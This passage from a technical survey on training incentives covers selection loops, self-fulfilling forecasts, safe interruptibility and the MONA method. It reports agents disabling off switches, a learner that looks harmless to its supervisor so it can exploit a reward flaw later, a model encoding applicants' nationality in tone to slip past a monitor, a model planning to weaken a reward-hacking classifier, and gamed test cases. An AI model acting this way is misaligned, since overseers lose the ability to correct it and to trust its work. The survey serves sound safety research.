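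PBT produced cooperation even when T = 1, meaning that it compared rewards from a single step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this happened because an agent's actions are correlated across steps. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated one step ago and is receiving the benefit, whereas a habitual defector is receiving −½. As a control, they replaced PBT with an outer loop that followed the gradient of the total reward over the last T steps. Cooperation then appeared only when T was greater than 1.

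Whether selection favours manipulators also depends on who gets the easier data. In the comments on *IID vs Myopia*, one reader argued that evolutionary algorithms would favour them in general. Demski answered that if the whole population answers the same stream of questions, an easier question helps everyone, so manipulators gain no advantage, and the reader withdrew the argument. In Krueger and colleagues' experiments, each learner has its own copy of the environment, so a learner that manipulates its environment gets the benefit itself.

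Their remedy, context swapping, breaks that link by moving the learners among the copies after every step. A learner that cooperates now improves the next reward of whichever learner follows it in that copy. If there are more learners than steps in an interval, no learner returns to its own copy before the next round of selection. With swapping, the results on both tasks returned to nearly what they were without PBT, except that with 10 learners and T = 1 the agents still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

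Swapping failed in a more realistic simulation of a news recommender trained only to predict clicks. In this simulation, showing users an article increases their interest in its topic, and users who like what they see come back more often. When PBT selected among 20 recommenders on accuracy, accuracy rose faster, and so did the drift in the users' interests and in the mix of users. At the same accuracy, PBT caused more drift above 60 percent accuracy and less below it, so weak predictors could pass a check that stronger ones would fail. Swapping didn't noticeably reduce the drift under PBT. Krueger and colleagues think swapping is unsuitable here because the copies diverge, and the best recommendations for one population of users may be wrong for another.

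A reviewer should list every point at which somebody keeps one run and discards another, including early stopping, choosing the best random seed and live tests of competing versions. The safest fix is to score all candidates on recorded data that none of them could have influenced, but this doesn't measure live performance, which is often the reason for the comparison. The philosopher Carlsmith, who discusses these experiments in his report *Scheming AIs*, expects outer loops to exert much weaker pressure than gradient descent in many cases. That is plausible for a single choice among a few runs, but less so for population-based training (PBT), which copies parameters directly and repeats the selection throughout training.

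### Q-learning with a discount factor of zero

Setting γ = 0 is the most obvious way to make an agent short-sighted, and for a simple policy gradient it works in the prisoner's dilemma. The REINFORCE method, which Krueger and colleagues used as their baseline, changes the parameters by

α × reward × ∇log π(action)

where π(action) is the probability that the policy gave to the chosen action. The reward contains a bonus of 1 if the previous action was to cooperate. That bonus is the same whatever the agent does now, and ∇log π averages to zero over the agent's current choice, so the bonus contributes nothing to the expected update. What remains is the ½ that defecting gains.

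This also answers Carlsmith's concern that training might reinforce a cooperative policy when earlier cooperation puts the agent in a good situation, where it gets more reward than expected. Training does reinforce the current action more strongly in that case, but the updates toward cooperating and defecting still cancel on average.

Q-learning lacks this cancellation. With γ = 0, the agent keeps an average of past rewards for each action and picks the action with the higher average, except that in the experiment it acted at random 10 percent of the time. If it always preferred cooperating, the averages would settle at −0.05 for cooperating and 0.45 for defecting. If it always preferred defecting, they would settle at −0.95 and −0.45. Defecting is better by ½ in both cases, but the agent changes its preference during learning, so its averages mix rewards from both. A run of defections starts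 with one reward of ½ and continues with −½ each time, while a run of cooperation starts with −1 and continues with 0. Long runs therefore make cooperating look better than it is.

In 10 of 30 runs, the agent ended up cooperating most of the time, typically 80 to 90 percent, with both averages near −0.07. Longer runs of 50,000 steps did not eliminate this behavior, but context swapping did so in every run.

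The abstract reports that Q-learning sometimes fails, but an appendix shows that this depended on how the agent was started. Krueger and colleagues put it in the cooperative state and gave it one made-up memory of defecting for a reward of −½. Without such a start, it always learned to defect. The result shows that γ = 0 doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but not how often ordinary Q-learning would fail.

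Anyone who uses these tasks to test a training pipeline should include the outer loop, vary the starting values and use many seeds. If a third of runs fail, five runs have a 13 percent chance of missing the problem, and ten runs have less than a 2 percent chance.

### Changing the gradient estimator

A forecaster trained on live outcomes has a stop-gradient only because the code differentiates the score with the outcome held fixed. Replacing that derivative with a policy gradient removes it, even if the score and the data source stay the same. The difference is easy to miss in code:

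```
# derivative of the score, outcome held fixed
y = world(p)
p = p + alpha * dS_dp(p, y)

# policy gradient
noise = sigma * randn()
y = world(p + noise)
p = p + alpha * S(p + noise, y) * noise / sigma**2
```

The second version tries slightly different reports and moves toward those that scored well, whether they did so by being accurate or by changing the outcome. For the earlier event with probability 0.8 + 0.2(p − 0.8), the first version settles at the honest 80 percent and the second at 90 percent. Treutlein and Hudson point out that learning a score for each possible report has the same effect. Code that tries reports at random, fits their average scores and picks the best also ends up at 90 percent.

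Learning to exploit such a weak influence takes a lot of data. Under the quadratic score, reporting 90 instead of 80 percent raises the average score from 0.680 to 0.692, while single scores vary by about half a point. Distinguishing the two averages with reasonable confidence would take roughly 17,000 outcomes for each report. A small forecasting project might never collect enough data to detect the difference, but a service that makes millions of predictions could detect it quickly.

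This result is consistent with the prisoner's dilemma, where a policy gradient stayed short-sighted, because the two cases concern different influences. A policy gradient with γ = 0 has short-horizon myopia but not stop-gradient myopia. It credits an action with all its effects on its own reward, including those that pass through the world, but not with its effects on later rewards.

| Training method | Credits an answer for changing its own outcome? | Credits an answer for making later questions easier? |
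|---|---|---|
| Derivative of the score, outcome held fixed | No | No |
| Policy gradient, γ = 0 | Yes | No |
| Policy gradient, γ above 0 | Yes | Yes, within an episode |
| Q-learning, γ = 0 | Yes | Not by design, but it can happen |
| Outer loop, separate live data for each run | Yes | Yes |

A team can move from the first row to one of the others without anyone deciding to remove a safeguard. For example, it might pretrain a language model on text by differentiating the score of each recorded word, then improve the model's forecasts with reinforcement learning on resolved questions. If people acted on those forecasts before the questions resolved, the reinforcement learning would reward steering.

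A project can check for this by running its training code on a simulated event with a known response, like the one above, and seeing whether the report settles at 80 or 90 percent. For projects that need a policy gradient, Treutlein and Hudson mention decoupled approval as a way to keep the omitted influence blocked. In decoupled approval, the action the agent takes and the action the overseer judges are drawn separately at random, so the first action's effect on the judgement averages out of the update.

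### People who act on the predictions

Predictions can also shape behaviour when neither the gradient nor any outer loop rewards that influence. Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about a forecasting system trained purely for accuracy. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* lists self-fulfilling prophecies and a nudge toward a more predictable world among the problems in the story.

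The story started a debate about whether such a system would look for self-fulfilling answers. *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (John_Maxwell, 2019) argued that it wouldn't by default. The system's model of the world might include a machine called Predict-O-Matic, but nothing would mark that machine as itself, and it would have no access to its prediction before making it. Hubinger disagreed, arguing that training favours simple models, so a network that needed a model of itself would reuse its existing prediction machinery and would therefore treat the machine in its world model as itself.

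Lukas Finnveden argued that if predictions affect the data later used to score them, a model that happens to find self-fulfilling answers has lower loss, so training that searches enough should end up with such a model. He also argued that this probably won't happen if developers train the model on data it can't affect and then freeze the model. His first claim is too strong for ordinary gradient descent on live outcomes, which doesn't directly credit the model for influencing them, but it fits random search over models well.

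Demski's own example in that discussion needs no such search. A person regularly asks the system to predict what they will do, and often does what it predicts. The system learns which of its predictions come true, and those are the ones that work best as suggestions. The person's behaviour becomes more regular, which improves the predictions, and the cycle repeats. Together, the system and the person optimize for predictability, although neither is trying to. If the system learns to anticipate this process, it may skip ahead and predict the habit the person would eventually have formed.

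Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a person at first chooses among five evening activities with equal probability, and the system predicts the same one every evening. The person follows the suggestion 30 percent of the time and otherwise follows habit, and each evening's choice shifts the habit a tenth of the way toward that activity. The prediction is right 44 percent of the time on the first evening and about 78 percent after a month. To a developer, the accuracy curve would look like excellent learning, even though the system's prediction never changed.

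In Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, users' interests drifted in this way even without PBT, though PBT made the drift faster and larger. Krueger and colleagues stress that removing an incentive to change people's preferences doesn't create an incentive to preserve them. They consider this an advantage in many cases, since people should remain free to be persuaded by good arguments. But it also means that inspecting the training code can't rule out this kind of drift.

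The check has to happen in deployment. The operator can withhold predictions from a random share of users and compare what the two groups do. A gap between the groups measures the influence, and a gap that widens over months suggests a feedback loop. The operator can also break the loop by training only on outcomes from people who didn't see a prediction, which keeps the predictions' effects out of the training data. But such a system predicts what would have happened without it, so its forecasts can be wrong for the people who read them.

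### What the trained model aims for

Even if none of these routes exists, the gradient determines only what training rewards. In *Partial Agency*, Demski allowed for a model that gives short-sighted answers throughout training but has less short-sighted values. Similarly, Shah was doubtful about the whole approach because a model that can reason and is really trying to maximize something about the world could work out for itself that the ignored influences are useful.

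Carlsmith's report distinguishes two kinds of episode. The *intuitive episode* is the unit the designers choose to call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The *incentivized episode* is the period after an action over which training directly penalizes the model for ignoring consequences. If the intuitive episode in a prisoner's dilemma is one day, but training pushes the agent to sacrifice today's reward for tomorrow's, the incentivized episode is longer than a day. The outer loops and the Q-learning result are both examples of how this can happen. The incentivized episode can't extend past the end of training, because no update can respond to consequences that haven't happened yet.

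An overseer can partly get around that limit by rewarding an action for its predicted consequences. *MONA* (2025), for example, does this deliberately. It optimizes each action only for its immediate reward, but that reward can include the approval of an overseer who considers long-term consequences.

A model's aims can also extend beyond the incentivized episode. In Carlsmith's example, developers train a model to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. "Get coins in the next ten minutes" and "get coins for all time" may earn the same reward, but training might favour the second because it is simpler. Humans are a partial precedent, since some people care about consequences a trillion years away even though evolution has never selected for them. Carlsmith also thinks that training models to pursue long-term goals makes aims beyond the episode more likely, even if the training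 episodes are short.

A more recent analysis, *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* (2026), considers models that pursue reward for its own sake. Such a model might want reward only for the current episode, or for every copy that shares its weights. Pretraining could favour the broader aim, since people usually write about an AI model as one individual. The post tentatively gives these probabilities for near-future models, assuming that they seek reward at all:

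| Aim | Probability |
|---|---|
| Reward on the current episode only | 55% |
| Reward beyond the episode, hidden during training to protect the aim | 25% |
| Reward beyond the episode, not hidden | 20% |

These judgements rest on thin evidence. In one transcript, researchers asked a model to write instructions for a classifier that detects reward hacking, meaning getting reward in ways the designers didn't intend. The model planned how to weaken the classifier subtly, although nobody would apply it to that episode. But the researchers had built this model to exhibit reward hacking, so its behaviour is weak evidence about ordinary training. As evidence for the opposite view, the post mentions that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes expresses concern about a conversation ending, which suggests that it partly identifies with the single conversation.

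Keeping episodes independent removes the incentive to acquire a longer-range aim, but it also removes much of the pressure against one that is already there. A model that cares about other episodes but can't affect them behaves like one that doesn't care, so training does little to remove the aim. When episodes do interact, helping another copy lowers the model's reward now, so training discourages it. Context swapping may have an advantage here, because a learner that invests in the future of its environment gives up reward while another learner gets the benefit. Nobody has shown that this works on the aims of a large model, and a model that understands the arrangement could behave well during training to keep its aims.

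Models may also have aims that span less than an episode, or no aims of this kind. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes models that pursue the return on a single action, which would usually behave like reward-seekers but might be less likely to try to take over. The discussion in *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* includes the view that current models don't seek reward at all and just have a collection of habits that were rewarded in training. The reply there is that evidence from several models increasingly contradicts this view.

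Better measurements would help settle the dispute. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) propose one, developed with OpenAI, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. A follow-up list from Apollo Research, *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, still includes the question of whether reward-seeking makes a model harder to align. According to the list, the strongest case for concern involves models that please their overseers now in order to accomplish something else later.

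A reviewer can offer the trained model the trade that training was supposed to make unattractive, such as giving up 1 point in this episode so that another copy gets 10 in the next. If the model accepts without being told to be generous, it isn't choosing only for reward in the current episode. A refusal is harder to interpret, because a model hiding a longer-range aim would also refuse if it thought accepting might lead to retraining. The reviewer can therefore repeat the test, varying whether the model has reason to believe anyone will train on the result. A model that refuses only when it expects training is responding to something beyond the episode.

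## Choosing the target for an agent that may be interrupted

An agent that learns while people supervise it may learn to avoid the supervision. Whether it does depends partly on which next action the bootstrapped target uses. Two learners that both put a stop-gradient on the target can still learn to treat an off switch in opposite ways.

Q-learning and Sarsa both estimate Q(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s. After a step that pays r and leads to s′, they use these targets:

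- Q-learning: r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)
- Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that actually comes next

Q-learning uses the best next action, whether or not the agent takes it. Sarsa gets its name from the sequence it learns from: state, action, reward, state, action. In code the difference is one line, and the stop-gradient is the same for both:

```
next_q = max(Q[s_next])          # Q-learning
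next_q = Q[s_next, a_next]       # Sarsa
target = stop_gradient(r + gamma * next_q)
```

### An operator on the direct route

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for reaching a goal. The direct route crosses a square where, half the time, an operator makes the robot wait, which ends the episode with no reward. A detour carries a penalty of 2 but passes a button that disables the interruption, so the robot always reaches the goal. Rewards are not discounted, and each state-action pair has its own value estimate.

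On the interruption square, the robot can continue for a reward of 10 or wait for a reward of 0. The log records forced waits as ordinary waits. Sarsa therefore values the direct route at ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5 and the detour at −2 + 10 = 8, so it disables the interruption. It would do so whenever the operator interrupted more than 20 percent of the time. Q-learning uses the larger of the two rewards, so it values the direct route at 10 and does not disable the interruption. The forced waits lower only its estimate for waiting, which is already the worse action.

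In this example, the robot's decision depends on whether the target includes the operator's action, and removing the stop-gradient doesn't change the decision under either Q-learning or Sarsa. Q-learning's errors can all be zero at once, so the full gradient settles on the same values, 10 and 8. With Sarsa, the one-sample full gradient moves the estimates on the interruption square from 10 and 0 to 7.5 and 2.5, but their average is still 5, so the robot still takes the detour.

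### What the log records

Suppose the log instead records the action the robot chose, "continue", even when the operator made it wait. The interruption then becomes part of how the environment responds to the robot's choice. Continuing appears to yield a reward of 10 half the time and 0 otherwise, so the value of the direct route falls to 5. The robot now learns to disable the switch, even though the Q-learning update rule is unchanged.

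The line to look for in a review is the one that stores the transition:

```
a_chosen   = agent.act(s)
a_executed = operator.override(s, a_chosen)
buffer.add(s, a_executed, r, s_next)     # not a_chosen
```

The choice of target comes up in any system with a safety filter. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes action replacement, a standard design in which a checker swaps an unsafe action for a safe one before execution. Developers then have to decide whether to give the learner the original action or the replacement.

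Multi-step returns can also undo Q-learning's indifference to interruption. If the target adds up two real rewards before it bootstraps, the estimate for the direct route includes the reward after a forced wait and drops to 5. Longer returns were one of the more effective remedies for runaway estimates in the Atari survey, but a designer who lengthens them to stabilize learning may give the agent a reason to avoid its operator.

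Sarsa is easy to fix. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) proposes Safe Sarsa, which computes the target using a next action sampled from the agent's own policy instead of the one the operator imposed. Expected Sarsa, a related method described by Sutton and Barto, averages the values of the possible next actions, and it has the same effect if it weights them by the agent's own probabilities.

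| Learner | Action in the log | Direct route | Detour | Disables the switch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Executed | 10 | 8 | No |
| Safe Sarsa | Executed | 10 | 8 | No |
| Sarsa | Executed | 5 | 8 | Yes |
| Q-learning, two-step returns | Executed | 5 | 8 | Yes |
| Q-learning | Chosen | 5 | 8 | Yes |
| Any method that scores whole episodes | Either | 5 | 8 | Yes |

*Enter the Matrix* (2017) argues that if switching off learning whenever someone presses the button amounts to ending the trial, the agent still collects less reward in that trial. It proposes moving the agent into a simulation where it seems to carry on and collect its reward. That would raise the direct route's value to 10 even for a learner that scores whole episodes, but only as long as the agent can't tell the simulation from the real environment.

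### The theorems on safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions during training, its own choices approach those that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. In the strong version of this property, the shortfall in value goes to zero. In the weak version, only its average over time has to. They prove four results:

- Q-learning has the strong property.
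- Sarsa lacks even the weak one. In their counterexample the agent settles for a reward of 0.9 per step instead of 1, so as never to enter the state where interruptions happen.
- Safe Sarsa has the strong property.
- An idealized, uncomputable agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment has the weak property. They offer this as a counterexample to the idea that a superintelligent agent must resist being shut down.

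The results for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa assume that the environment is finite, that the agent can get from any state to any other, that rewards are bounded, and that step sizes shrink at the usual rate. They also assume that the agent's own choices become greedy in the limit while it still tries every action in every state infinitely often.

An operator who always stepped in at a certain square would prevent that exploration. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the emergency button fail at random, less and less often. The proof holds, for example, if the button fails with probability c/log t at step t, with c no greater than 1. With c = 1, it would still fail 7 percent of the time after a million steps. A smaller c makes failures rarer but slows exploration. In the robot example, the operator steps in only half the time, so the robot sees both outcomes and the button can work every time.

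The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that the agent observes the full state. Suppose that on half of all days the interruption square is covered in ice that only the operator can see, and crossing it then would cause a crash worth −20. If the operator makes the robot wait on exactly those days, the log contains crossings from dry days only. Q-learning values the direct route at 10, although without the operator it would be worth −5 on average. The agent now depends on supervision, even though it doesn't resist it, and its estimates don't reflect that dependence. Discarding the interrupted episodes gives the same wrong value, and Orseau and Armstrong warn that such filtering is likely to introduce a bias.

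### The off-switch gridworld

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small test of this kind for neural-network agents. The agent walks through a warehouse to a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. A square on the way has a 50 percent chance of freezing the agent until the episode ends at step 100, and a button off the direct path turns the freezing off. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the task, the direct route scores 42 when nothing interrupts the agent, and the route past the button scores 38. When frozen episodes are included, the direct route averages about −29, so an agent that maximizes reward has a strong reason to press the button.

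A2C, an on-policy method that adjusts the policy directly, learned to press the button that disables interruptions. Rainbow, an extension of the deep Q-network, ignored the interruptions, as the theory predicts, but only after Leike and colleagues changed Rainbow's code to update on the executed action instead of the proposed one. They also cut its multi-step returns to one step to avoid "partial on-policy behavior".

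In a companion task, the agent should not ignore interference. On its way to the gold, it can drink whisky for 5 points, but 90 percent of its actions are random afterward. Rainbow drank the whisky because Q-learning values the states after the drink as if the agent could still walk straight to the gold. With a Sarsa target, the same network learned to avoid the whisky.

Rainbow's success shows that the property can hold in a neural network, but the theorems cover only learners with a separate estimate for every state and action. Suppose a network can't distinguish continuing from waiting on the interruption square and gives both the same value. Half its data there yield 10 and half yield 0, so the shared estimate is 5 at the TD fixed point. Q-learning then disables the switch even if it logs the executed action and uses one-step returns. Forced actions also make the data more off-policy,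 which increases the risk of divergence with function approximation.

### Which learners respond to supervision

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that the difference is not explained by on-policy versus off-policy learning, to which Leike and colleagues attributed it. They study environments where the executed action can depend in any way on the state and the agent's whole policy, so a supervisor can inspect the policy before letting the agent act. An agent could escape such a supervisor by changing its situation, for example by disabling a switch, or by changing its policy to look harmless.

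They prove that tabular Q-learning converges to the values that would be optimal without any supervisor if every action is executed in every state infinitely often. Virtual Sarsa, an on-policy method that works like Safe Sarsa, converges to the same values if its policy also becomes greedy. Neither learner has an incentive to escape the supervisor by changing its situation or its policy. Ordinary Sarsa, which they call Empirical Sarsa, has an incentive to change its situation but not its policy. It converges if its equations have a solution, but they don't always have one. Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and keep those that score well, have both incentives.

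Their main experiment shows the difference. An agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and in reality, and 10 percent of the time it gets the option it didn't choose. The reward for completing the task is 0 in simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward adds 1 in either case. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor forces the agent to abort, which gives a reward of −3. The table gives the results, with average rewards calculated from these numbers. It also includes results from the off-switch task and a smaller whisky task.

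| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward | Disables off switch? | Drinks whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 | Yes | No |

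For each algorithm, all 100 runs on the simulation task ended with the same policy. Q-learning keeps getting caught because every forced abort lowers its estimate for aborting but doesn't change its estimate for exploiting the flaw. The evolution strategy behaves well in the simulation so that the supervisor will let it exploit the flaw in reality. An honest agent would average a reward of 1.8. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are preferable here despite their low reward, since their failures show the overseer that the reward is wrong. That seems right if someone is checking for those failures.

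No algorithm in the table handles both the off switch and the whisky correctly, but a designer can fix this by choosing which action to log in each case. Logging the executed action for the off switch and the chosen action for the whisky would make Q-learning ignore the off switch and avoid the whisky. This works only if the interference depends only on the policy's action probabilities in the current state, so it would not work for a supervisor who simulates the policy in other states.

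The important open case is policy-gradient methods. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods can easily be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt ran an extra experiment in which the environment favoured whichever actions the policy made unlikely. The policy-gradient method REINFORCE ended up with a different policy from all the other algorithms, and Langlois and Everitt left the explanation to future work.

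### Tests on language models

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the gridworlds into text and gave them to four language models from 2025 without telling the models the goal. The safety score on the off-switch task is the reward from episodes without an interruption. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.3, Qwen3-235B-Instruct 30.4, GPT-5-mini −17.8 and GPT-4.1-mini −45.9.

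Models with negative average scores often failed to reach the goal within the limit of 50 steps. Their low scores don't show resistance to shutdown, because an agent that walked straight to the button and then to the goal would score 38, only 4 points below the best possible score. The high score isn't evidence of safety either. When Çağatan and Zhao inspected the best model's episodes, they found that it mistook the interruption square for an item to collect and walked into it on purpose. Anyone using this task therefore has to look at the routes as well as the score.

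Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models with reinforcement learning, but not on the off-switch task, so their training results don't test the theory here. Their main algorithm, GRPO, learns no value function and compares the total rewards of whole episodes. In the robot example, such a method would reinforce the detour, 8 against 5. This kind of training lacks the protection that Q-learning gets from its target, so a designer would have to supply it in some other way.

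### What an indifferent agent can still do

Even when Q-learning works as intended, it removes only the agent's motive to disable the switch to avoid interruptions. If the button lay on a shortcut that saved 1 point, Q-learning would value the shortcut at 11 and the other route at 10, so the agent would take the shortcut and disable the switch as a side effect. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets a stricter standard, that the agent must be unable to tamper with the mechanism. It advises developers to build shutdown and override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, as system-level privileges. The two approaches complement each other, since a barrier is easier to maintain against an agent that has no reason to get past it.

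Indifference to interruption can also be inconvenient. Orseau and Armstrong mention a robot that people stop every night at 2 a.m. Ideally it would leave its work in a safe state beforehand, but an agent that plans as if nobody will ever interrupt it has no reason to. They suggest that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

An interruption can also cause failures after the operator hands control back. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated drones whose policies carry a memory of recent observations. During an override, that memory keeps updating on a flight path the policy didn't choose. Interruptions made information about the task harder to recover from the memory and raised the risk of collision afterwards. The best of three redesigned memories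 cut collisions after interruptions by 74 percent relative to the standard one, without hurting performance on uninterrupted flights. An interruption test should therefore keep running after control is handed back and count later failures.

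## Limiting how far ahead a language model is trained to look

Developers often train language models on one reward for a whole conversation or task, which credits every step with whatever came after it. Two methods remove some of that credit. Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA) ignores the rewards of later steps, so it aims at short-horizon myopia. The other method, a form of stop-gradient myopia, blocks the gradient that runs between positions in a text through the network's stored record of that text, so a bad prediction of one word doesn't train the network to process earlier words differently.

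### How MONA assigns credit

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed the method in *MONA* to prevent multi-step reward hacking, which takes two or more steps that increase the reward only in combination. Developers usually change the reward when they notice a hack, but MONA is meant to prevent hacks that nobody notices.

Each step's credit is its immediate reward plus an approval score, which is an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be later:

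```
# ordinary reinforcement learning
credit[t] = r[t] + gamma * credit[t + 1]

# MONA
credit[t] = r[t] + approval[t]
```

This is a small change to a policy-gradient system. The code collects episodes as usual, splits them into single steps, adds the approval scores and runs the normal update. The agent can still learn actions whose benefits come much later, but only if the overseer expects those benefits. In TD terms, MONA replaces the bootstrapped part of the target, γv(s′), with the overseer's forecast, made without seeing what happened next. The new target needs no stop-gradient because it doesn't depend on the learner's parameters.

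Farquhar and colleagues use a causal diagram to prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control the current state, reward and approval, but not later ones. The agent can therefore still gain by fooling the overseer about the current step. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that fit inside one step, such as code that recognizes the test inputs and returns memorized answers. If a task has only one step, MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning differ only in the approval score, so a designer has to choose steps small enough for an overseer to judge.

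### The coding, loan and camera experiments

Two of the three experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from 2024, on two-step tasks. MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning got the same feedback and differed only in how they assigned credit.

In the coding task, the model wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then a program, which it had to run against its own tests. Another model scored each test for correctness, but not for whether the tests covered the problem. Suppose a program passes 60 percent of a demanding set of tests and 100 percent of a trivial set, and both sets earn the same score q. Ordinary training credits the test-writing step with q + 0.6 for the demanding set and q + 1 for the trivial set, so it favours trivial tests, whereas MONA credits the step with q for either set.

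After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to write tests that an incorrect program could pass. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and a program that returned its input unchanged. This earned 0.016 more reward than actually sorting, because of a small penalty on length. Later it settled on programs that returned a constant. The MONA agent earned less training reward, but its programs did better on held-out tests, across ten random seeds.

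The loan task tested whether an agent would hide information from a monitor. The model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the summary. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision perfectly, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. The reward was 1 for making the rewarded decision and −1 otherwise, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

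The MONA agent scored about that much. The ordinary agent scored well above it, and the monitor almost never flagged it. The ordinary agent had learned to describe the same finances in a gloomier tone for English applicants, whose applications were labeled as rejections in the data, than for Welsh ones. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in an application, the ordinary agent's performance dropped sharply and the MONA agent's hardly changed.

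A mistake in one run suggests that the monitor didn't teach the ordinary agent to hide nationality. The monitor's sign was flipped, so the agent was rewarded for mentioning nationality, but it still used tone instead. Farquhar and colleagues think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality. The experiment still shows that ordinary credit assignment can produce a hidden code, which matters more here than what the monitor contributed.

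The third task, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push both boxes in and collect the reward twice. Agents that were given good approval scores and planned only one step ahead did the task as intended. Agents with longer planning horizons blocked the camera increasingly often.

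In a further test on this grid, Farquhar and colleagues started MONA from an agent that already blocked the camera every time, and training removed the behavior. So MONA doesn't work only by keeping the agent from discovering the hack. But the agent had ideal feedback, because the approval scores came from a policy that already solved the task properly. The feedback in the language-model tasks was much cruder, but the model needed little guidance there, since an ordinary summary or set of tests was a good enough first step. None of the three tasks shows how well MONA would work on a long task where the agent has to rely on approval for most of the planning.

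Results from a fourth environment were inconclusive because ordinary training produced no stable hack for MONA to prevent. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at low prices. The agents tried several ways to collude, including hiding their price limits in the digits of their bids, but never settled on one.

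### When approval depends on outcomes

Letting the overseer see what actually happens is an obvious way to improve its forecasts. Farquhar and colleagues tried a mild version of this in the loan task. A frozen copy of the model read each summary and made the loan decision, and the reward for that decision became the summary's approval score. The agent being trained could no longer coordinate with its own later step, but it learned to influence the frozen copy through the tone of the summary. The hack came back even though the optimization was still myopic.

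Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of computing approval from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer computes approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts how the step would help if the overseer finished the task | Excludes plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how the step would help if the agent continued | Excludes plans the overseer doesn't understand |
| Asks a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster may expect a hack to succeed and not mention it |
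| Finishes the task in a simulator and uses the reward | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | Rewards any hack that works there |
| Lets the agent finish the real task | Recreates ordinary reinforcement learning |

The ranking is based mostly on argument. The main experiments used the second method, and the frozen copy resembles the fourth, so only those two points on the scale have language-model results.

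*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) began to fill the gaps by replacing the ideal approval with a learned one. Two simple classifiers estimated how likely an action was to belong to the intended behaviour or to the hack, and the reward was the difference between the two estimates.

| | Ordinary training | MONA, ideal approval | MONA, best learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 91.5% | 0% | 0% |
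| Behaves as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Training steps | About 1 million | About 1 million | 1,536 |

The first two columns come from result files that the original team released, so they confirm the published numbers without repeating the training. The third column is new, and its zero is easy to misread because the agent had very little training and failed at the task about 88 percent of the time. An agent that can hardly push a box into a hole won't block a camera first. Heath also makes this point, and adds that most configurations ran with a single seed. Heath didn't test approval based on rollouts, where the danger appeared in the original experiment.

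### What MONA costs

Suppose a MONA agent's approval score is the expected value of the next state under some expert policy. In every state, the agent then picks the action that maximizes r plus that value. This is the standard policy-improvement step of reinforcement learning, so the agent's policy is at least as good as the expert's, as measured by the reward. If the expert policy is optimal, the agent's policy is optimal too. MONA can therefore outperform the expert whose values it learns from, but if those values come from a policy that hacks the reward, the MONA agent will learn to hack it too.

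In practice nobody has the optimal value function. Farquhar and colleagues mention the 37th move that the program AlphaGo played in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought it was a blunder and only later saw that it was brilliant. An overseer would have disapproved of the move, so MONA would probably never have taught it. In Go this would be a pure loss, because the rules define winning exactly. When the reward is flawed, as in the coding task, giving up some of it can improve the actual work.

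A compromise is to credit each step with the next few rewards and use approval for everything beyond them. Crediting more rewards tends to increase both performance and the risk of hacking, but neither is guaranteed to change smoothly. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small problem where an agent that looks one step ahead collects a reward of 91 and one that looks two steps ahead collects −91. A short-sighted agent can also take the first step of a hack because that step is rewarded immediately, and then have the rest of the hack within its horizon.

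Farquhar and colleagues recommend against training today's systems with MONA and suggest improving monitoring first. They make an exception for cases where even a low rate of disguised failures would be unacceptable, because training against an imperfect monitor can teach a model to evade it. There appears to be no public report of a laboratory using MONA to train a deployed model.

### Why next-token training is not myopic between tokens

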